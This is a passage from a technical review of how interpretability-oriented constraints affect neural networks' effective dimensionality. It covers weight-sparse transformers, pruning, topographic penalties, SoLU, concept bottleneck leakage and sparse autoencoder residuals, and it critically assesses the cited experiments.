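These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, and its author later thought the average might have given more faithful circuits. One suggestion in the later discussion was to remove random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, so that a circuit can't rely on one convenient combination of removals.

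At least one of the original circuits passed a harder test, in which it was used to predict a mistake by the full model. Gao and colleagues found that their model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

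### Interpreting single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines one weight at a time on ordinary text, which avoids having to choose a task. It tests whether a short description can capture when a weight matters.

They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short computer programs. They then restored the weight only where a description applied. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that this brings back, while inverse is the share that comes back when they restore the weight everywhere else. The score is

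score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters where the current token is "import" or "from".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the descriptions on text that was not used to write them. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on a single new sample and the percentage that passed a stricter test based on the average over ten new samples.

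| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m (general text) | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Their abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for the sparse models, which matches neither column. Another version of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, in line with the single-sample column. The ten-sample figures are more trustworthy because a weight's score can depend on the text used to test it. In Pythia-70m, only about half of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the sparse models.

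The two story models have the same architecture, so their unexplained weights can be roughly compared. About 98 percent of the sparse model's weights are zero. If that share is the same throughout the model, 1,000 entries of its weight matrices include about 20 nonzero weights, of which about two pass the stricter test and 18 don't. In the dense model, about 15 of the same 1,000 weights pass and 985 don't. The dense model therefore has more interpretable weights, but also far more that remain unexplained.

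Part of the gap may arise because single weights are a poor unit of analysis in dense models. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss when removed. The sparse models had many such weights, and roughly a quarter of those passed the stricter test.

The test also defines interpretability narrowly. A description specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most descriptions depend only on whether particular tokens appear at or next to the current position. Weights that respond to meaning or to longer context would fail even if a person could explain them, so the rates may be too low. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four tested models stayed the same.

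### Pruning a finished network

Developers often make networks sparse by pruning weights after ordinary training, which takes much less compute than training with sparse weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning also makes an image classifier easier to interpret. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image, then trained the pruned models further to recover accuracy. The control was a dense model given the same further training.

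Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang measured how much more cleanly the network divided into clusters than a copy with shuffled weights. The difference rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70 percent sparsity and 1.03 at 90 percent. Further training without pruning left it at 0.27.

Zhang found that the pruned models did not have smaller circuits than the dense model. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions. The method resembled Gao and colleagues', but it limited the amplification caused by normalisation and compared circuits that reproduced their models equally well. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0 percent of its nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models contained 15.6 to 15.9 percent. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the dense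 model's.

Counting weights instead of nodes would have given the opposite impression, because the pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as before at 70 percent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 percent. But pruning had removed weights throughout the models, and the circuits held at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before. The 16-fold difference in Gao and colleagues' work calls for the same caution because it is a count of edges. The replication's smaller node counts suggest that sparse training does more than reduce the number of connections, but they come from the pruning method whose faithfulness is in doubt.

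Zhang also tested whether each class's circuit contained the weights that class depended on. In a model pruned to 70 percent sparsity without further training, restoring the removed weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage pruning had done to that class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or in random sets of nodes undid at most 42 percent.

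Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise the computation around the constraint, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. That would reconcile the results, but the two groups studied different tasks and kinds of data. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this directly. The models at 90 percent sparsity were also about 20 percentage points less accurate than the dense one, so only the comparison at 70 percent is close to loss-matched.

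### Dimension in networks with a fixed rotation

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports the PR for a network with a "sparse" modification, but uses the word in a different sense. Oskin trained 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. Each model's last step compares the residual stream with one direction per vocabulary token. In an ordinary model, the earlier layers mostly write in directions nearly perpendicular to these output directions.

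Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network. The dense version mixes all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The sparse version groups neighbouring coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which swaps the two numbers and flips the sign of one. The rotation matrix is therefore sparse, but the network's weights and activations are not. In both versions, a penalty pushed the first half of the network to stay perpendicular to the output directions and the second half to line up with them.

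The table gives the average PR over the first seven layers. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | PR (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 (17 to 56) |
| Dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 (42 to 64) |
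| Every layer aligned with the output | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 (9 to 21) |

A rotation can't change the PR by itself, so the differences must come from how the networks trained with it in place. The surrounding weights can almost completely undo the sparse rotation by relabelling coordinates, but not the dense one, which may be why the sparse version stayed closer to the ordinary model. The difference between 24 and 30 is small next to the range across runs, and the ordinary model also lacked the penalty, so the rotation alone can't explain it. Oskin also excluded runs whose PR had collapsed by the end of training, so the PR itself affected which runs entered the averages.

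Neither rotation counts as an interpretability constraint, because neither makes units, connections or features easier to read. Oskin used them to control the geometry of the network and found that they made training more reliable. He suggests that developers could choose the network's coordinates for readability. In another experiment, a penalty made the early layers' activations nearly uncorrelated along a randomly chosen set of axes. Task accuracy and the PR stayed about the same, but random axes have no particular meaning to a person.

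The last row of the table is closer to a readability constraint. A penalty pushed every layer to align with the final prediction, so that someone could read the developing answer by applying the model's output step to any layer. The usable models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but their PR was 14, compared with 24 for the ordinary models.

The constraint lowered the PR, and so the number of directions, but made the computation harder to follow. In the ordinary model, the feed-forward layers (which process each token position separately) added 255 to the score of the predicted token. In the constrained models, they added 9,103 on average while the attention layers subtracted 8,113, so these large contributions nearly cancelled and the answer depended on what remained. Neither the PR nor the benchmark scores would have revealed this.

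### Sparse activations and dead units

A strict limit on the number of active units per input may leave some units permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues found that a moderate limit improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but a strict one made it worse.

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) studied much stricter limits in small image models. Each model contained a variational autoencoder that compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed it. They attached an SAE with 8,192 units to an earlier layer and trained the two together while reducing the number of active SAE units per image from 500 to 50. In a second version, they penalized the total size of the activations instead of setting the number of active units.

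A unit counted as dead if it responded to fewer than one image in a thousand. With the fixed number, 34 percent of units were dead at the end of training for simple black-and-white shapes, and 63 percent for coloured three-dimensional scenes. With the penalty, the figures were 42 and 91 percent. Another 100 rounds of training revived none of the dead units for the simple shapes and lowered the share of dead units for the scenes by only about 3 percentage points.

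Meanwhile, the overall disentanglement score, the mutual information gap, showed no clear collapse. It is high when each property of the picture, such as shape or position, is encoded mainly by one number in the representation. The score averaged between 0.14 and 0.23 in all four conditions, and reconstruction error stayed stable. Roy and colleagues conclude that global scores can hide a collapse in interpretability.

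The contrast is weaker than it looks because the disentanglement score applies to the ten numbers in the autoencoder, while the dead units are in the SAE. The score also varied so much between runs that a substantial change could have gone unnoticed. In one condition, it averaged 0.226 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.248.

Dead units affect any count of dimensions. If 91 percent of an SAE's 8,192 units are dead, only about 770 remain, which effectively caps the participation ratio of its activations at about 770. Comparisons of effective dimensionality as a share of layer width should therefore also report how many units are alive.

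A dead unit isn't necessarily a loss for interpretability, since it leaves one fewer unit to explain. The number of units that specialise in one property of the picture is more relevant. For the coloured scenes, this number fell from 905 to 328 as the fixed number of active units dropped from 500 to 50. For the simple shapes, the paper gives conflicting numbers at the strictest limit. One table lists 1,188 specialised units, while another lists 328 and gives 1,188 as the number before the limit tightened.

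## Networks trained to keep related units close together

Topographic training uses the locality constraints introduced in the first section. A penalty pushes neighbouring units on a sheet to respond alike or to have similar incoming weights, which might let a person label whole patches instead of thousands of separate units. Most of this work comes from neuroscientists who want to explain why the cortex has a similar layout.

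Several groups have measured the PR of topographic networks, so it is better documented than the PR of weight-sparse transformers. It is usually lower than in unconstrained networks. But a penalty that makes units resemble one another lowers the PR almost by definition, so a lower PR alone doesn't show that the network represents anything more simply.

### How TopoLoss works

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced TopoLoss, a penalty on weights that works in both image and language models. They arrange a layer's units on a grid that is as close to square as possible. Each input to the layer has one weight per unit, so its weights form a map over the grid, much like the pixels of a picture. TopoLoss shrinks each map by a factor of three in both directions and enlarges it again, which blurs it. It then compares the blurred map with the original:

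L_topo = −(1/M) Σ (C_i · C_i′) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C_i′‖)

Here C_i is the map for input i, C_i′ is its blurred copy, and M is the number of maps. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if blurring changes nothing except the map's overall scale. Training then minimises

L_total = L_training + τ L_topo,

where a larger τ gives smoother maps, usually at some cost to the task. In convolutional image networks, which apply the same filters across the whole picture, the grid holds filters instead of single units.

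### The TDANN result and the performance objection

An earlier penalty acted on responses instead of weights. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), Margalit, Lee and colleagues trained an image network called the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN). Its penalty is low when responses are more strongly correlated between nearby units than between distant ones. The main version learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and another learned to sort pictures into categories.

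In a late layer, the penalty lowered the PR from 27.8 to 13.2 in the network trained without labels and from 76.8 to 42.7 in the network trained on categories. The training task had a larger effect than the penalty, since the category network had a higher PR with the penalty than the other network had without it. Margalit and colleagues regarded the lower values as more brain-like because the PR of the corresponding region in their human recordings averaged 16.7.

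The penalty also lowered the main network's accuracy. A linear classifier trained on its representation identified 43.9 percent of objects correctly, compared with 48.5 percent without the penalty. Deb and colleagues recount an objection from *Local lateral connectivity is sufficient for replicating cortex-like topographical organization* (Qian, Dehghani and colleagues, 2024), which produced topographic networks by connecting neighbouring units within a layer. The objection is that dimensionality may have fallen because the networks performed worse, and not because of their topography. This is plausible because Elmoznino and Bonner found higher effective dimensionality in trained networks than in untrained ones, so a network that has learned less might have a lower PR for that reason alone.

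### Testing performance against smoothness

Deb and colleagues tested the objection by training image classifiers and small language models with different values of τ. They calculated the PR from 20,000 ImageNet photographs for the image models and from 8,192 text samples for the language models. They also measured smoothness by plotting the correlation between units' responses against the distance between the units and taking the difference between the highest and lowest correlations.

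The PR correlated significantly with smoothness in both kinds of model, but not with performance in either. Deb and colleagues concluded that topography rather than performance accounts for the lower dimensionality.

The language models give the best support for this conclusion. Topographic versions of GPT-Neo-125M scored about as well as the ordinary version on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, so a large drop in ability can't easily explain their lower PR. But similar benchmark scores are weaker evidence than equal loss, because models with similar scores can still differ in loss. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model with a penalty similar to the TDANN's. The model matched an ordinary one on a standard set of language-understanding tasks and scored slightly lower on BLiMP, but its validation loss was 3.075 compared with 2.966, which corresponds to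 a perplexity about 12 percent higher.

The lack of a significant correlation with performance is weak evidence too. Deb and colleagues describe about ten relevant image models and nine language models. If each model is one data point, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 with ten models, or 0.67 with nine, to be significant at the usual 5% level. A fairly strong link between performance and dimensionality could therefore have gone undetected.

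Plotting different architectures together may also have hidden a link between accuracy and PR. The image models included ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, which was more accurate at similar levels of smoothness. This difference could obscure the relationship even if accuracy and PR fell together within each architecture.

Deb and colleagues tested whether the two correlations differed and found that they did. Whether this answers the objection depends on how the test handled signs. If performance falls and smoothness rises as the PR falls, one correlation is positive and the other negative. With nine models, a standard test would find a significant difference between correlations of 0.6 and −0.8, even though they are similar in strength.

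The design is also correlational. Raising τ increases smoothness and tends to reduce accuracy, so either change could explain the lower PR. A more direct test would be to stop training an ordinary network when it reached the topographic network's accuracy, then compare their PRs. If the ordinary network still had the higher PR, lower accuracy couldn't be the whole explanation.

#### Layers outside the penalty

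The measurements covered all the convolutional layers in the image models. In the language models, they covered only the layers that TopoLoss constrained, the first of the two layers in each feed-forward block. Attention, the second feed-forward layer and the residual stream could have become more complicated without the experiment detecting it.

Applying the penalty more widely doesn't completely close this gap. Rathi and colleagues penalised the output of every attention and feed-forward layer before the network added it to the residual stream. They did not directly penalise the stream itself, which later layers read from.

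Rathi and colleagues also found that a network can satisfy a spatial penalty in an uninformative way. When corresponding units had the same position in every layer, the model lowered its penalty by passing one spatial pattern through the whole network, so the tidy maps in its layers were mostly copies of one map. They prevented this by shuffling the positions separately for each layer.

### How much of the fall follows from the penalty

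The PR depends only on the units' variances and the correlations between them, not on the units' positions. Randomly rearranging the units of a trained topographic network on its sheet would destroy the smoothness but leave the PR unchanged. Topographic penalties raise the correlations between units more or less directly.

The TDANN's penalty is defined to make nearby units respond similarly. TopoLoss does this indirectly, by making nearby units' incoming weights similar. If a layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two units' summed inputs equals the cosine similarity of their weight vectors. Real inputs are correlated, and the activation function changes the result further, but similar weights still tend to produce similar responses.

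A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a layer has N units, each with variance 1, in groups of g. Two units in the same group have correlation r, and units in different groups are uncorrelated. The sum of the covariance eigenvalues is the total variance, N. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries of the covariance matrix. Each unit contributes 1 for its own variance and r² for each of the other g − 1 units in its group, for a total of N(1 + (g − 1)r²). Therefore

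PR = N² / (N(1 + (g − 1)r²)) = N / (1 + (g − 1)r²).

TopoLoss shrinks its maps by a factor of three in each direction, so g = 9 is a natural choice. With r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3, and the PR falls to a third. The table gives the results for 900 units in 100 groups of nine.

| Correlation within groups | PR | Effective rank | Strict rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
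| 0.25 | 600 | 756 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 501 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 164 | 270 | 900 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This calculation does not depend on the task or on what the units represent, so any penalty that produced the same correlations would produce the same PR. How much dimensionality falls also depends on the measure, since a correlation of 0.5 lowers the PR by two thirds but the effective rank by less than half.

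The same reasoning works without separate groups. If all N units in a layer have equal variance, the PR is N/(1 + (N − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between different units. In a very wide layer, this is close to 1/q, so a PR of 27.8 corresponds to a typical correlation of roughly 0.19, and a PR of 13.2 to roughly 0.28. The TDANN's fall in PR may therefore reflect only a modest increase in the correlation between its units.

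Smoothness and the participation ratio both depend on correlations between responses, so Deb and colleagues' significant result partly follows from how the two measures are defined. Smoothness also depends on where the correlated units are, so the two measures don't always change together. But a penalty that raises correlations between neighbours will usually raise smoothness and lower the participation ratio.

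#### Redundancy and what a patch label leaves out

The fall can still reflect a real change in the layer. If TopoLoss reached its minimum, every map would match its blurred copy apart from scale, and a version with one ninth as many values would determine it. For a sheet of 48 by 48 units, the units' summed inputs could then vary in at most 256 directions instead of 2,304, assuming the enlarging step is linear. The activation function could add directions afterwards.

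Trained TopoNets don't reach that extreme, but a compression experiment suggests they move toward it. Deb and colleagues shrank the constrained weight maps of GPT-Neo-125M by 80 percent, reducing the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. The topographic models kept most of their performance, especially those with the strongest topography. Neighbouring units in these layers were evidently largely redundant, and in that sense the layers became simpler.

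How much this helps a reader depends on how similar the units in a patch are. In the model with groups of nine, suppose that each unit is the sum of a private signal and a signal shared by its group, and that the shared signal accounts for a fraction r of the unit's variance. At r = 0.5, a person could write 100 labels instead of 900, but those labels would cover only half of the variance. The other half would be unexplained and spread over all 900 units. A reader could not tell this from the PR of 300, because it is neither the number of patches nor the number of units.

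The PR would be easier to interpret in a network with a topographic layout but no similarity penalty, because the training objective would not reward correlation between neighbouring units. Neighbours that share inputs would still be somewhat correlated. *Deep Neural Networks with Biologically Inspired Local Connectivity and Topographic Organization* (Rechtorík, 2026) investigates whether such a layout can emerge from the architecture alone.

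### A lower PR without a readable map

*Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) separated correlation from spatial order more clearly than the TopoNets experiment did. Truong and Hasson trained small networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). One layer had 121 units on an 11-by-11 grid. The penalty applied only to immediate neighbours, making their incoming weights similar in some networks and their activations correlated in others. Truong and Hasson trained ten networks at each of six strengths of each penalty, and ten ordinary networks for comparison.

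The PR fell as either penalty became stronger, and was generally lower than in the ordinary networks. But only the weight penalty produced smooth maps. The activation penalty produced stripes of high and low activation, and its maps were less smooth than those of the ordinary networks by a standard measure. These networks reduced the penalty by making some pairs of units almost identical, while other neighbours stayed different.

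With the activation penalty at its strongest setting, about 21 percent of all unit pairs had a correlation near 1. If all 121 units had equal variance, the formula above would limit the PR to about 5, whatever the other correlations were. So a penalty meant to create topography can lower the PR without creating topography. This supports the simpler explanation that correlation, rather than spatial order itself, reduces dimensionality.

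The TDANN experiments contain a similar case. At the penalty strength that gave the self-supervised network clear patches of units selective for categories such as faces, the network trained on categories had none in the same layer, even though its PR had fallen from 76.8 to 42.7. The drop in PR alone could have wrongly suggested that a map had formed.

At the lowest penalty strength, by contrast, the PR in Truong and Hasson's networks was higher than in the ordinary networks. For the activation penalty, this may be because neighbours were on average less correlated than in the ordinary networks, despite the penalty. The weight penalty did make neighbours more correlated, so the higher PR must come from something else, such as weaker correlations between distant units or more even variances. The simple group model can't explain this because it varies only the correlation within groups.

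### Complexity within units and across the sheet

Truong and Hasson also measured how individual units behaved. They calculated the entropy of each unit's summed input over 10,000 test images, which is higher when the values are more varied, and the share of images for which its output was zero. The two penalties changed the units in different ways:

- With the weight penalty, units were silent on fewer images than in the ordinary networks, and stronger penalties reduced the silence further. Their entropy was higher than in the ordinary networks at every strength for the photographs, but only at the two lowest strengths for the digits.
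- With the activation penalty, units became silent on more images as the penalty grew stronger.

For the photographs, a strong weight penalty therefore gave a layer with fewer effective dimensions but units with more varied responses. Complexity may have moved from the layer as a whole into its units. A unit that responds to more images is often harder to label, because the label has to fit more cases. Truong and Hasson interpret the result more favourably, as greater sensitivity to the input. The entropy figures need some caution, because larger activations can raise entropy without making a unit's responses more complicated, depending on how the calculation divides the range of values. The share of zeros doesn't have this problem.

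The penalties reduced accuracy slightly. On the photographs, ordinary networks reached 78 percent, those with the activation penalty 77 to 78 percent, and those with the weight penalty 74 to 77 percent.

Complexity can also move from one part of the sheet to another. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained image networks in which every location learns its own weights and a penalty keeps neighbouring weights similar. Units near the centre of the sheet developed varied preferences for the orientation of edges, while units toward the rim became increasingly alike. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images toward the bottom right, the varied region also shifted, staying where the images contained the most useful information.

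Lu and colleagues then disabled a quarter of the units. At a medium penalty strength, disabling the most varied regions cut accuracy from 36 to 10 percent, while disabling the most uniform regions cut it only to 29 percent. In networks without the penalty, where variety was almost constant across the sheet, disabling the slightly more varied regions reduced accuracy less than disabling the others.

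A single PR for such a sheet combines two very different regions, the centre and the rim. It could fall because the rim had become repetitive, even if the centre remained as hard to read as before. Since the network depends mostly on the centre, an average over the whole sheet would make that region look simpler than it is. Calculating the PR separately for patches of equal size would show how the two regions differ.

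### Orderly wiring and varied dynamics

Some spatial constraints act on the length of connections instead of the similarity of neighbours. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, studied such constraints in recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another over time. They placed 100 units in a three-dimensional box. An ordinary sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of all the weights. The spatial version first multiplies each weight by the distance between the two units it connects and by their communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between them along all possible routes.

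Sheeran and colleagues trained one set of networks to remember a location and choose the option nearest to it. They trained another set, made of units that send brief spikes as biological neurons do, to recognise spoken digits. In both sets, the spatial penalty made the wiring more modular and lowered the entropy of the weights, meaning that fewer connections held most of the total strength. They call this wiring "readily interpretable" given the constraints. In their example network, however, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the total weight was only −0.28 at the end of training, so a linear fit on length would explain about 8 percent of the variation in that share.

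The eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix, which describe how patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate after small disturbances, changed in the other direction. The spatially constrained networks had a smaller leading eigenvalue, and their eigenvalues were more even in size (higher spectral entropy). Sheeran and colleagues suggest that varied dynamics compensate for the limits on the networks' structure.

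This looks like complexity moving from structure into dynamics, but the evidence is not strong enough to establish it. One weakness is that the two spectral results overlap, because reducing a dominant eigenvalue also makes the whole set more even. For example, if one of 100 eigenvalues is 10 and the others are 1, the spectral entropy is 6.46 bits. Reducing the large one to 3 raises the entropy to 6.63 bits, close to the maximum of 6.64, without adding any new pattern of activity.

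As the spatial penalty grew stronger, the eigenvalues also lost their imaginary parts, which Sheeran and colleagues attribute to increasingly symmetric weights. Imaginary parts correspond to oscillation, so the constrained networks' dynamics were simpler in that they had fewer oscillating patterns, even as their eigenvalues became more similar in size.

Spectral entropy here is computed from the weights, so it differs from the logarithm of the effective rank used elsewhere for activations. Activations also depend on the inputs and on the units' nonlinear responses. A network with many different eigenvalues could still have activity in only a few directions if its inputs excite only a few patterns. Sheeran and colleagues report no PR or other measure of dimensionality for the activations. Multiplying the weights by distance and communicability also changes the overall strength of the penalty,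 so two networks with the same penalty setting may not be penalized equally strongly.

A more direct test would be to record activations throughout many trials in both kinds of network, matched for task loss. If the spatially constrained networks had simpler wiring but a higher PR over time, that would be much stronger evidence that complexity had moved into the dynamics.

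## Networks trained for one meaning per unit, and what they leave out

Topographic penalties allow a unit to mix several features as long as its neighbours mix similar ones. Other methods aim for one meaning per unit, either by changing the network or by fitting a more readable description to it. In both cases, features that don't fit can persist without appearing in the labels or in a count of dimensions.

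### SoLU and the features in small activations

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested the activation function from *Softmax Linear Units* in the feed-forward layers of language models. The function, SoLU, multiplies each unit's summed input by a share that depends on all the units in the layer:

SoLU(x_i) = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

The exponentials give the largest inputs nearly all the share. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single unit, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This creates pressure during training to give important features their own units.

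Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then added a layer normalisation after SoLU. This step subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With it, models of 1 to 64 layers matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, so the comparison is close to loss-matched.

Some of the researchers examined 60 units from each kind of model at five sizes, without knowing which model a unit came from. They spent one or two minutes per unit on the text that activated it most strongly, and counted the unit as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With samples of 60, the standard error of that 9-point difference is also about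 9 points, so the largest model may not have benefited at all.

The extra normalisation accounts for some of the gain, since a 16-layer model with it but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. The researchers also lost confidence in the test. They explain in a note added after publication that strong activations reveal little about whether a unit has one meaning in general, especially when the architecture favours readable strong activations.

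The researchers found signs of other features in the weak activations. They compared text that activated the same units to different degrees, before and after normalisation. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that responded to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but he found the difference striking.

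A calculation shows how a feature can disappear and return. Suppose a layer has 200 units and two features, each with a summed input of length 10. One feature uses a single unit, and the other is spread evenly over ten.

| Stage | Length of the single-unit feature | Length of the spread-out feature |
|---|---|---|
| Summed inputs | 10 | 10 |
| After SoLU | 9.9 | 0.55 |
| After normalisation | 14.1 | 14.1 |

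After SoLU, the spread-out feature has about 1/320 of the variance of the single-unit feature, even if both are active equally often. If they occur on different inputs, normalisation gives them equal lengths again (ignoring any learned rescaling). When both are active on the same input, the single-unit feature gets nearly all of the softmax share, and normalisation can't restore the balance because it rescales the whole vector by the same factor.

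If the layer has ten features of each kind, with one active at a time and no shared units, the PR is about 10 after SoLU and about 19 after normalisation. Measuring only the activations that the researchers interpreted would miss half of the features, although the next layer receives them all at full strength. The SoLU experiments didn't measure dimensionality, so this example illustrates the risk and is not an estimate of how many features were hidden in the real models.

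*Softmax Linear Units* also treats the loss results as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features spread across neurons and recovered when normalisation let them through. Normalisation may also have helped by making training more stable, which was the original reason for adding it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has units whose meanings are chosen before training. People label the training examples with named concepts, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and the first part of the network learns to predict those concepts. The second part predicts the final answer from the predicted concept values alone. A user can see which concepts led to an answer, and can change a value to see whether the answer changes.

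In concept leakage, a unit's value carries information about the answer beyond the concept the unit is labeled with. Suppose a model must distinguish zebras from tigers, and its only relevant unit is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept can't separate them. But if the unit outputs 0.91 for zebras and 0.97 for tigers, the second part of the model can tell them apart with a threshold of 0.94.

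Graded values can easily carry such codes, because ten values with 100 distinguishable levels each allow 10²⁰ combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten yes-or-no concepts. Training the two parts together encourages leakage, since the first part can reduce the final error by adjusting its concept values slightly. Leakage can also occur when the parts are trained separately, because a concept predictor's confidence often depends on details of the image other than the concept.

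Rounding each value to 0 or 1 reveals the leak. In the example, accuracy on zebras and tigers falls from 100 to 50 percent, since both now have the value 1. Rounding can also lower accuracy when there is no leak, because a value of 0.6 may reflect real doubt about whether an animal is striped, but the zebra and tiger values reflect no such doubt.

No linear measure of dimension would detect this leak. The bottleneck has at most one dimension per concept unit, whether or not its values are rounded. The leak also adds very little variance. If half of the images show unstriped animals with a value of 0, and the rest are split equally between zebras and tigers, the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 accounts for about 0.2 percent of the unit's variance.

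Some designs add a side channel, a set of unlabelled units that bypass the concepts. This helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, and makes it less necessary to encode other information in the concept values. But the second part of the network can then rely on these units instead of the named concepts. A side channel adds dimensions, though the PR barely changes if its activations are small, and a count of only the concept units leaves it out.

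### What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer does not change the network, so the layer's PR stays the same. The SAE imposes sparsity and, ideally, single meanings on a description of the activations. Whatever the description omits remains in the unexplained residual.

A residual can hold little of a layer's variance and still be high-dimensional. Suppose an SAE reconstructs 90 percent of a layer's variance, spread evenly over ten directions, while the other 10 percent is spread evenly over 990 other directions. The reconstruction has a PR of 10, the residual has a PR of 990, and the whole layer has a PR of about 12. Most of the directions are in the residual, but this can't be inferred from the variance explained or the whole layer's PR.

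Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual in the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the residual from the original activation, and tested it on another 97,000. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

If an SAE misses a feature completely, and the feature's direction overlaps little with the others, the feature's contribution to the residual is the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can recover. Mistakes that the SAE introduces, such as activating the wrong dictionary entry or giving the right one the wrong strength, are harder to predict linearly because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

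The map typically explained about half of the variance in the residual, with a range of 15 to 72 percent depending on the SAE. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with more active entries. A linear function of the activation predicted the squared length of the residual better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance for most layers and SAEs.

In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed number of active entries reduced the linear error but hardly changed the nonlinear error. This suggests that larger dictionaries gradually capture missing features but leave some error that extra width hardly reduces. In some other layers, though, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. Allowing more active entries reduced the nonlinear error too.

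Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts differ by training new SAEs on each. These SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. Dictionary entries learned from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences fit the idea that the linear part contains more missing features, but they are small.

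Replacing a layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss, and adding either part of the residual back reduced it roughly in proportion to that part's size. So the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise that has no effect on later layers.

It is still unclear how much of the nonlinear error comes from complexity in the network. Engels and colleagues think most of it comes from the SAE's mistakes. If so, restoring the error helps because it cancels those mistakes, and a better description could remove the error without finding new features. A stronger encoder, which searched for a better set of active entries for each activation, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error nearly unchanged. The dictionary itself may therefore contribute to the nonlinear error.

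They checked the interpretation on artificial data made from SAE reconstructions, adding known amounts of noise to either the input or the output. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated with the added noise, with coefficients of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial data made from random feature directions. The split is therefore informative only if real features are arranged somewhat like those in an SAE's dictionary.

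Later work has found problems in the reconstructed part as well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and weighted each dictionary entry by its share of the total activation on each input. The entries with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable and more redundant. The dictionaries had 4,000 to 128,000 entries, yet the ten most frequently active entries accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation in the median SAE and more than 30 percent in some.

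An average over all entries hides this, because a rare entry counts as much as one that is active almost everywhere. Stricter sparsity may make the problem worse, since sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant entries, including in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture for GPT-2-small. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates features into finer units or mostly concentrates the activation in fewer units.

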